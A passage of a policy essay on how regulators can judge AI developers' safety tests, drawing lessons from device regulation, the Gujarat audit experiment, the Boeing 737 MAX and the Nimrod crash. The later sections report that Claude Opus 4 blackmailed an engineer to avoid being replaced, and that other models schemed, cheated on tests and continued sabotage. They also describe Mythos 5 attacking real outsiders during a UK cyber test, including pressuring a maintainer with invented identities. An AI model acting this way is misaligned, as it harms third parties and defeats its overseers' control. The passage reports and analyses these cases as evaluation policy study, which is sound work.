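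Hall calculated that about 99.55 per cent of 510(k) submissions had not led to a recall of the most serious kind, and that more than half of such recalls concerned problems that arose after a device went on sale, such as manufacturing mistakes. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) followed individual devices from 2008 to 2019. Makers recalled 10.7 per cent of the 28,246 devices cleared by comparison and 27.1 per cent of the 310 with premarket approval. For the most serious recalls, the figures were 0.8 and 5.2 per cent. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found that makers had recalled 6.2 per cent of plastic surgery devices cleared by comparison, and 0.3 per cent for the most serious reasons.

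Pacemakers go through the stricter process because they are more dangerous than powered wheelchairs, and officials also watch them more closely afterwards, so it would be a mistake to conclude that comparisons protect patients better than trials do. To find out whether the comparison route lets through devices that a trial would have stopped, researchers would need to follow similar devices that took different routes. The nearest thing in the 2011 study is the 13 high-risk devices among the 80 cleared by comparison. Even for those, according to the review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, trials might have been too small to reveal the faults.

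Recalls are also a crude measure, since a recall counts once whether the device reached 50 patients or 50,000. The low recall rate among devices cleared by comparison rebuts the idea that they are generally dangerous. But it does not answer the Institute of Medicine's objection, because it does not show that the comparison would have caught the devices that turned out badly.

### How small additions add up

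Suppose each new device may be up to 10 per cent riskier than its predicate. The first successor can carry 1.1 times the original risk and the second 1.21 times. The eighth can carry

1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1

times the original risk, and the twenty-fifth more than ten times, although no single comparison ever showed an increase of more than 10 per cent.

The law doesn't allow a new device to be 10 per cent riskier than the old one, but officials would rarely notice if it were. If 3 per cent of patients with an old hip implant need repeat surgery within five years, a 10 per cent higher risk would raise that to 3.3 per cent with a new implant. A trial would need about 53,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level.

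Risk does not necessarily rise at every step. Some new devices are safer than their predicates, and the ASR XL's 95 ancestors formed a branching family rather than a single line. Premarket approval has a similar problem, because makers can change an approved device repeatedly through supplements. Dubin and colleagues cite research in which the typical number of supplements ranged from 6.5 to 50 per device, enough to turn some devices into essentially different products.

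The drift is more predictable for AI, because developers build each model to be more capable than the last. A company that releases two models a year would reach its eighth successor in four years. Keeping the baseline fixed prevents the drift. If every successor's risk has to be within 10 per cent of the original model's, the eighth can carry at most 1.1 times the original risk, the same limit as the first.

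### Weaker safeguards when a rival goes first

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities require which safeguards, uses both a fixed baseline and a moving one. A model crosses the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, so improvements since then do not raise the baseline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, uses the same date. The threshold for hacking is looser because it refers to removing "existing bottlenecks" to cyber operations without giving a date.

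The moving baseline is in a clause headed "Marginal risk". If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" what has happened, and it may make the change only if:

- it judges that this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
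- it keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to back this up.

This wording dates from 15 April 2025. OpenAI was still applying the framework in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its model Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 version.

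One reasonable argument for such a clause is that if criminals can get the same help from a careless rival, strict safeguards at OpenAI mostly inconvenience honest customers, who may then move to the rival. The requirement to remain more careful than the other developer also prevents the simplest kind of race, in which two companies with the same clause take turns weakening their safeguards.

But a third company without the clause could lead both of them to weaken their safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 per cent of harmful requests and the third company's stop 80 per cent. The last condition would let OpenAI drop to 81 per cent. The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent a harmful change, but OpenAI makes that judgement itself, and the clause does not require a government to agree. The framework also defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or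 hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack on a single hospital would fall far below that threshold, although OpenAI says that its other safety measures cover lesser harms.

A second weakly protected model can also add risk when it is no better than the first, because criminals can switch to it the same day the careless company repairs its safeguards. The word "keep" suggests that OpenAI would then have to strengthen its own safeguards again, but the clause sets no deadline.

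A less conspicuous passage, which may matter more in practice, lists "baseline risk from other deployments" among the things OpenAI's internal safety group considers when deciding whether the safeguards for any launch are sufficient. This passage has none of the clause's conditions, so a rival's release could influence an ordinary decision without a public acknowledgement.

### When an equal product stays available

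The comparison is good evidence against a block when officials cannot do anything about the other product. If the free model's weights are already on thousands of computers, keeping an equally capable Heron off the market would deny defenders a useful tool while criminals could still use the free model. This holds even if both models are dangerous and the existing risk is unacceptable, as long as that risk is permanent.

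A rival that runs on its owner's machines is different, because officials may be able to restrict it too. Suppose Alder argues that Heron adds no new risk because a competitor's model already poses the same risk, and the competitor defends its model by citing Heron. Both claims are true, so officials who assess one model at a time will allow both, even though blocking both might protect the hospitals. Officials should ask whether they could act on the two products together.

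Developers sometimes argue that a product adds no new risk because others will soon have the same abilities. In a plan for cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote that the most advanced hacking abilities are unlikely to stay within a few American laboratories for long. That is probably right, given how closely open models have followed closed ones. But even if criminals will have an equal model in six months, they don't have one now, so blocking a release could still delay their access to those abilities.

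### What would show that two models are equal

A test that finds no difference between Heron and the free model may have been too small to detect one. Suppose each model attempts 20 realistic attacks on practice networks, and Heron succeeds in 12 and the free model in 10. The difference is not statistically significant. But if the attempts are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Heron's success rate relative to the free model's runs from 21 percentage points lower to 41 points higher, so the result is compatible with a very large increase in danger.

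To check a claim of equality, officials should decide beforehand how large an advantage they could tolerate, say 10 percentage points, and ask for a test that can rule out anything larger. If Heron succeeded in 520 of 1,000 attempts and the other model in 500 of 1,000, the confidence interval would run from about 2 points worse to 6 points better, so Heron would pass.

The tasks have to be hard enough to reveal differences between the models. Anthropic found that even its small model Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the demonstration that Amazon had reported. This showed that the demonstration was easy, not that Haiku was as good at hacking as Fable 5. Comparing success rates alone is also not enough. The Preparedness Framework counts an outcome as new if existing tools could not achieve it at that scale, for that kind of attacker or at that cost. Heron is not equal to the free model if it finds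 the same security holes in an hour instead of a week, or if a beginner can use it to find holes that only an expert could find with the free model.

Testers also need to try equally hard to find out what each model can do. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a model at its most capable settings, with the best available tools and almost no refusals, and with further training if the company plans to release the weights. Even then, the framework treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Criminals can retrain a free model and strip out its refusals, so testers should do the same. They should test Heron with and without its safeguards, in case the safeguards fail.

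Unusually, Alder benefits here if its own product does badly. Its engineers could spend a month getting the best out of the free model and only an afternoon on Heron, and still report accurate numbers. Officials can compare the report with what Alder tells its customers. If Alder advertises that Heron finds holes no other model can, it will have trouble arguing that criminals would gain nothing from it.

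## Tests and safety cases produced or paid for by the developer

Alder's report on Heron could make officials too confident even if every number in it were accurate, because Alder chose the tests, decided when to stop and wrote up the results. A firm hired by Alder would also have reason to favor Alder. Officials still can't ignore such reports, because drug companies, aircraft makers and AI developers run most of the tests on their own products.

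### How an accurate test can mislead

A developer may test the wrong thing. Alder might try Heron on a practice network that resembles a modern office, but hospitals often run old equipment that nobody can update. If Heron performed poorly on the office network, that would reveal little about the danger to hospitals. An AI model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual, as Volkswagen's cars did in the laboratory, even if nobody programmed it to.

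The time spent testing matters just as much. Suppose Heron has a serious jailbreak that takes a skilled tester 200 hours to find on average, with an equal chance of success in every hour. Testers who stop after 40 hours will miss it 82 per cent of the time, and testers who stop after 300 hours will miss it 22 per cent of the time. Testers who miss it can truthfully report that they found nothing, however long they searched, so a report that leaves out the hours is hard to interpret.

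Selective reporting can weaken the evidence from even a good test. The test described earlier, which 95 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of unsafe ones pass, raised the officials' confidence that Heron is safe from 90 to 97.7 per cent. Suppose Alder runs four independent versions of the test and reports only the best result. An unsafe model has a 59 per cent chance of passing at least one, and a safe model is almost certain to. Officials who knew Alder had done this would raise their confidence only to 93.8 per cent, which is too low to allow Heron's release.

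In 2008, Turner and colleagues measured how selective reporting distorted the published evidence on antidepressants. They compared 74 trials registered with the FDA with what medical journals had published about them. The agency considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published all but one of these. They did not publish 22 of the other 36, and they presented 11 as positive. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, but the agency's figure was 51 per cent. The drug companies had paid for the trials, but the agency could judge them properly because it had the full set.

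Testers may also feel pressure. They can bias the results without inventing anything, by classifying a borderline answer as harmless or attributing an odd result to faulty equipment. This bias is hard to measure because outsiders rarely know what an honest tester would have reported. An experiment in India avoided this problem by measuring everything twice.

### Paid auditors in Gujarat

In the state of Gujarat, factories that could cause heavy pollution must submit a yearly audit based on three visits. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees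 for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories in two industrial regions over two years. A random half of them stayed in the old system, and the others got a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
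- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also took secret repeat readings at factories in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but by the colleges' readings only 41 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' figures were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'. The auditors seem to have been making up results that would pass without attracting attention.

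Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the readings in the old system falsely showed that a factory met the standard. The new system cut that share by about 80 per cent. These figures also give a rough idea of how strongly a pass indicated that a factory met the standard. If auditors never failed a clean reading, they passed about 65 per cent of the dirty ones in the old system and about 14 per cent in the new one. A clean reading was therefore only about 1.5 times as likely to pass as a dirty one in the old system, and about 7 times as likely in the new one.

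Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported more violations in the new one, so the new system did not simply attract more honest auditors.

Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also lower at factories in the new system than at the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The estimate is partly due to a few extremely dirty factories in the old system. Limiting the weight of their readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons for thinking those readings were real.

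Every factory in the new system got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show which one caused the improvement. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. AI test results are also harder to check than measurements of chimney smoke, because two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a jailbreak is serious. But a testing firm that hopes Alder will hire it again has the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat.

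### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

In American aviation, the manufacturer's own staff do much of the regulator's checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) appoints Boeing employees as "authorized representatives", who decide on its behalf whether parts of a design meet the rules. The FAA has far too few engineers to examine everything itself. It had an excellent safety record under this arrangement.

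The 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner from the 1960s. Its larger engines affected how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS, the pilots could not regain control, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

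The FAA had divided the work of approving the aircraft into certification plans. By November 2016 it had handed 79 of the 91 plans to Boeing's representatives. Their work included checking Boeing's assessment of how dangerous a failure of MCAS would be.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) lists information that did not reach the FAA. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the report, but it draws on Boeing's own documents.

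- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four of the representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. They feared that calling it new would mean "a greater certification and training impact". A representative agreed to the plan.
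- In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. Within hours it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

The FAA had some information about MCAS. Insurance Journal (2020), summarising an official timeline, reported that Boeing had mentioned MCAS at meetings in 2012 and 2013 without emphasising it. Boeing later failed to submit certification documents about the changes to MCAS, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the changes, but key certification engineers said they did not. Boeing could therefore say it had told the FAA even if the people who needed the information had missed it.

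Boeing's representatives also worked under pressure. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the schedule. In 2012, Boeing had cut 2,000 hours from one electronics testing programme to save money.

Some representatives spotted the fatal weaknesses. In 2015, one asked whether the failure of a single sensor could cause MCAS to act on a false reading, and in 2016 one raised concerns about MCAS activating repeatedly. Boeing did not properly address these concerns, and the FAA did not hear about those raised in 2016.

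The committee acknowledged that not all of this broke the rules. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that after both crashes, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's own simulator tests of how fast pilots react.

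### What the reform and the prosecution changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate critical flight controls without a command from the crew, including how the system can fail. The FAA must approve each representative individually, and supervisors who pressure them can face fines. The agency must also check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions about critical features.

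The reform law kept delegation but made it harder to hide information. Two months later, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021) was still urging the FAA to implement the law. In 2024, an expert panel created under the law found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced but not eliminated opportunities to retaliate against representatives. The watchdog still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, one of which is to update the rule on adding new technology to old designs.

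The criminal case was less effective. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company complied with the terms of their agreement. Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including a criminal fine of $243.6 million. Most of the money was compensation for airlines. A jury acquitted the only person charged, a former chief technical pilot.

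In January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The Justice Department said in May that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme for preventing fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal in December. The department then dropped its demand for a guilty plea in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety. The judge dismissed the case in November 2025, which left Boeing without a conviction despite its written admission. He said he doubted the deal was in the public interest.

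### What a safety case is

Boeing's information about MCAS was spread across many documents and offices. A safety case is meant to prevent this by bringing such information together in a single argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In several industries, such as petrochemicals, operators must submit a safety case to a regulator (Sujan 2016).

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument that breaks it into smaller claims, and evidence for each smaller claim. Alder's main claim might be that, for the next six months, Heron will not help an unskilled criminal to break into a hospital's network. Alder could argue that this follows from the four smaller claims below.

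| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Testers tried the methods that criminals will use | A list of methods, compared with records of real attacks | A common method missing from the list |
| The safeguards stopped those methods | Logs from 300 hours of testing | Successful attacks that Alder left out |
| The version on sale is the one tested | Matching digital fingerprints of the model and its filters | A later update |
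| Alder will notice new jailbreaks before criminals make much use of them | Drills in which hired attackers try to avoid detection | Attackers who went unnoticed for weeks |

Officials can challenge this argument row by row more easily than they could a 300-page test report. The layout also shows how doubts add up. If officials are 95 per cent sure of each of the four smaller claims, and the doubts are independent, they should be only about 81 per cent sure that all four are true. If any of them is false, the safety case no longer shows that Heron is safe, although it might be.

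Safety cases can also contain weak evidence. A 2007 procedure from Britain's Ministry of Defence allows a case to include "judgmental" information as well as factual, historical, analytical and test information, although experience with one of the ministry's own aircraft had recently shown how unreliable expert judgement can be.

### The Nimrod and the conclusion everyone expected

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case was only about a year old.

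The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 for the UK government's *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had done the first two phases of the safety case and a Ministry of Defence team the third, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The executive summary, reproduced as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blamed BAE Systems, the Ministry team and QinetiQ, and found that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

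The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was evidence, but weaker than it looked, because the fuel probably overflowed during refuelling in the air, and the permanent equipment for this dated only from about 1989. The RAF had also started to use the aircraft much more heavily in the late 1990s.

BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and the hot pipe was in both groups. At meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and later rated the danger from the pipe as "tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports, so its approval was no evidence that the work was sound.

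In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that military safety cases tended to become "self-fulfilling prophesies" because they argued that an aircraft was safe instead of looking for reasons why it might not be. He wanted them to be renamed "risk cases", kept short, and written with the crews and engineers who used the aircraft. Nobody at the Nimrod's home base had helped with its safety case, and very few people there knew that it existed.

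Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable if people use them properly. Wilkinson, replying to a critical paper by the engineer Nancy Leveson, complained that critics give too much weight to the Nimrod, but conceded that there is little rigorous evidence on whether safety cases work. Major accidents are rare, and it is hard to show that a safety case prevented one. The Nimrod is evidence that a safety case can fail badly, but a single example can't establish how often that happens.

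Officials could ask Alder for a second document that makes the strongest case that Heron is dangerous, written by people whose pay doesn't depend on the launch. If the writers tried hard and found little evidence of danger, that would be more informative than another argument for safety.

### System cards and risk reports

When AI developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card, which is a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, was about 120 pages long. It covered the model's resistance to harmful requests, its skill at hacking and biology, and signs that it might deceive people. In an invented scenario, the model often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it.

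Bad results such as this one, like the low scores that some Pentagon contractors reported, deserve more trust than good ones, although a frightening result can also promote a model by showing how capable it is. The good results in a card are harder to judge, partly because the developer usually sets the pass mark.

Cards also differ in timing and detail. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but didn't publish a card until about three weeks later, so people used the model in the meantime without knowing how it had done in safety tests. The card was only a few pages long.

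Risk reports go further by arguing for a conclusion. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report, essentially a safety case, on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work on their own initiative. The company argued that the models probably had no consistent hidden goals and would have few chances to act on any unnoticed, and concluded that the risk was very low but not zero. In February 2026 it promised to publish a risk report every three to six months.

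A report like this could repeat the mistake made in the Nimrod safety case, because the people who wrote it work for a company that has already released the model. Anthropic asked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to review the pilot report, and gave it material that the public could not see. METR read the report it was reviewing, which QinetiQ had not done in the Nimrod case. It broadly agreed with the conclusion but criticised some of the reasoning.

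### What outside evaluators could see

Developers also let outsiders test models before launch, but often only briefly. METR got an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 about a week before its release in February 2025, and early versions of o3 and o4-mini three weeks before their release in April. If a fault takes 200 hours to find, a small team could easily miss it in a week.

METR had better access for GPT-5 in August 2025. It could read the model's reasoning, and OpenAI answered a list of questions about how it had trained the model. METR could not check all the answers, so its conclusions depended partly on OpenAI's word. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR does not take payment from developers for such work, but a test is not independent if the developer controls what the testers may publish.

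Testers invited by a developer sometimes report unfavourable results. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published that advice in the system card and said it had since largely fixed the problem. In January 2026, Apollo spent a few days examining early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. The model remarked so often that it was being tested that good behaviour would have proved little, so Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Both cases reflect well on Apollo and Anthropic, but outsiders know about them only because Anthropic chose to publish them.

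Several groups have proposed rules for this work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has written a standard that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and openness. In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute proposed four levels of audit for AI companies. At the higher levels, auditors see more and rely less on the company's word.

The Gujarat experiment suggests what else such rules might need.

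| | New system in Gujarat | Common practice in AI | What officials could require for Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | The researchers, at random | The developer | A public body picks from an approved list |
| Who pays? | A central pool | The developer, or the assessor's donors | A fund that all developers pay into |
| Who checks the assessor? | Engineering colleges repeat 20 per cent of the readings | Usually nobody | A second team repeats some of the tests |
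| What rewards accuracy? | A bonus | Mainly reputation | A bonus for results that the second team confirms |

Choosing testers at random will be difficult at first. Gujarat had at least 34 audit firms, but only a handful of organisations can properly test a frontier model's hacking skills. Many of their staff used to work for the developers or might want to work for them. A developer also has good reasons to worry about giving a secret model to testers it did not choose. A fund and repeat tests would be easier to start with, because they work even with only a few testers.

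### Why officials should still want the developer's tests

Developers reply, correctly, that they know their systems best. Alder's engineers have watched Heron throughout its training and have far more computing power than any outside tester. If officials ignored everything Alder produced, they would lose most of what anyone knows about Heron.

The history of the 737 MAX supports this reply. A Boeing pilot found that a person might need more than 10 seconds to respond, and Boeing's own representatives asked the right questions about MCAS. If the FAA had received these findings, it would have had better evidence than it was likely to get from its own tests.

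In the Nimrod example, Haddon-Cave wanted to take the job of writing safety cases away from industry and give it to insiders, by which he meant the armed forces and their regulator. The example therefore supports the reply less than it seems to. He quoted an RAF commander who said that air and ground crews knew most about how the aircraft flew and had "the greatest personal interest" in its safety. Alder's engineers have the knowledge but not the same personal interest, because they won't be in the hospital when its computers fail.

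Officials can use Alder's tests without accepting Alder's conclusions. They can ask Alder to list its tests and pass marks before running them, and to hand over the complete logs, including logs of abandoned tests. They can also ask to talk to the engineers who ran the tests without a manager present. Then they can repeat a sample of the tests. Suppose Alder submits 50 results and officials pick 10 at random to repeat. If 10 of the 50 are false, and a repeat always exposes a false result, the officials have a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one. If only three are false, the chance is about 50 per cent.

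## Tests run by the state

Officials who repeat ten of Alder's tests are still working from a list that Alder wrote. When government staff run their own tests, they choose the questions, and Alder doesn't pay them. But before a launch, they usually have to test a copy of Heron that Alder lends them, for as long as Alder allows.

### How a government tests a model

Testers need to know which version of the model they are getting. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards.

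Testers use such a version for capability tests, which measure what a model can do without its protections. They might ask it to break into a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practice. In a safeguard test, they leave the protections on and try to get past them. A model can do well on one and badly on the other, so a report that Heron "passed" means little unless it names the test. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also runs alignment tests, which look for harmful conduct that nobody asked for.

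Time matters as much for the state's testers as for the developer's. In the earlier example, a jailbreak takes an average of 200 hours of skilled work to find. Five people working full time would miss it 37 per cent of the time in one week, but only about 2 per cent of the time in four weeks. Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 days of access, which would be enough for this jailbreak if the team was ready on the first day and looked for nothing else.

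The developer normally receives the results, because one purpose of the tests is to help it fix faults. Other officials may see them too. CAISI runs the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, and evaluators from across the government can take part in CAISI's tests. The public has no right to the results under any of the arrangements NIST has announced.

### CAISI's agreements and its 40 evaluations

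CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart and suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

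On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow tests in classified settings. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models.

That count shows that CAISI has experience, but not how many different models it tested, how long it spent on each or how often it found a problem. The public has seen only a few results. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They reported that jailbreaks already in circulation got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. CAISI's later published work has mostly been on Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, which anyone can download, so CAISI did not need permission to test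 them.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose government testers attack Heron's safeguards 300 times and never succeed. If each attempt has the same chance *f* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of a clean record in *n* attempts is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set that chance to 5 per cent:

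(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*.

If none of 300 attempts to get past the safeguards succeeds, officials can use the "rule of three" to be 95 per cent confident that the safeguards fail no more than 1 per cent of the time. If one of the 300 attempts succeeds, the limit is about 1.6 per cent.

A persistent criminal could still get through. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts is

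1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

So Heron could pass the government's test and still have an 87 per cent chance of failing against a criminal who makes 200 attempts. To be confident that this chance is below 5 per cent, officials would need to show that Heron fails in fewer than about 1 in 3,900 attempts, which would take about 11,700 attempts without a failure. Software can make that many attempts, though it may be less inventive than a skilled person.

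Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, but in real tests they rarely are, because testers tend to try variations on the same few ideas. If the 300 attempts consist of ten techniques with 30 variations each, and all the variations of a technique succeed or fail together, the testers have in effect made only ten attempts. A clean record would then be compatible with a failure rate of 26 per cent. Officials should therefore ask how many different methods the testers tried.

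Attackers' attempts aren't independent either. Attackers learn from each refusal and share what works, so the first success can make the next thousand easy. On the other hand, a criminal who repeats the same useless request 200 times gains nothing, and the developer may close the account after the tenth. The 87 per cent figure therefore illustrates the risk from persistent attackers but doesn't predict how often they will succeed.

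### Why a dangerous ability is easier to find than to rule out

State tests are much better at showing that a dangerous ability exists than at showing that it doesn't. If Heron breaks into a realistic practice network once, officials know it can do so, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with the tools, instructions and time it was given.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. This was good evidence of a dangerous ability, and it came from an institute with no product to sell. But no model, including the early version of Mythos it tested, had yet completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Within months, a newer version completed it in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder, so an official would have been wrong to take the earlier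 failures as proof that models couldn't do this.

Even a success can overstate a model's ability. The AI Security Institute was still building tests with active defenders, so a model that beats one of its older simulations might fail against a company whose security staff are actively defending its systems. Models also cheat, and one that finds the answer by a shortcut may look better at the intended task than it is. The institute built a monitor to catch cheating in its tests and warned that the cases it detected were a lower bound.

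Ruling out bad conduct is harder still, because the results depend heavily on the situation the testers invent. In one set of tests, the AI Security Institute found that no model sabotaged research unprompted. When the testers put models into the middle of sabotage already under way, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7 per cent of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did.

### A British test that reached real people

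In July 2026 the UK institute was comparing two cyber ranges. It did 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Mythos 5. In each run, a model worked alone over many steps to find a protected piece of data. The testers had left internet access on and switched off the developers' hacking filters, as was normal when measuring what a capable attacker could achieve.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which models took actions against real people and organisations unconnected to the test. Nine of these runs used Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and one used GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm but admitted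 that several cases had come close to causing it.

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. Security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. Nobody had been watching the models as they worked. Some runs also contained a mistake that made the task appear to have no legitimate solution, and nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone. These errors explain part of what happened, but Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs that gave it everything it needed.

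Nine runs out of 43 is about 21 per cent, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 attacks strangers. The runs were not independent, because one model left accounts and instructions online that later models found and used. The conditions were also unlike those customers get.

Outside experts disagreed about how badly the institute had behaved. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that "you just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the experiment good science and reasonable practice, although he too wanted purpose-built monitoring. Both views are reasonable, because testers must give a model internet access to learn what it does with it, but they can monitor the model while it has that access. The institute now requires staff to justify internet access each time, and is adding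 monitors that can block a model's actions during a test.

Lutnick had lifted the last controls on Mythos 5 less than four weeks before the incident began. The public argument in June had been about people misusing the models, but the British test revealed something the models might do without a criminal's help, which the institute had not set out to measure.

### What the replays added

The institute then investigated whether Mythos 5 had mistaken real people for part of the exercise. The model had called its targets "personas" in its reasoning. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet connection (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

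On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary so that the model doesn't run out of room. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real, unrelated person. They then let the model continue and, in separate copies, asked it directly about the target.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but this made no difference to what it did. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that real people would suffer. The size of the gap between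 the models' answers and their actions depended partly on how the researchers worded the question.

A model's answers to questions about right and wrong are weak evidence of how it will act during a difficult task, so officials can't use a set of questions in place of a test in which the model carries out a task.

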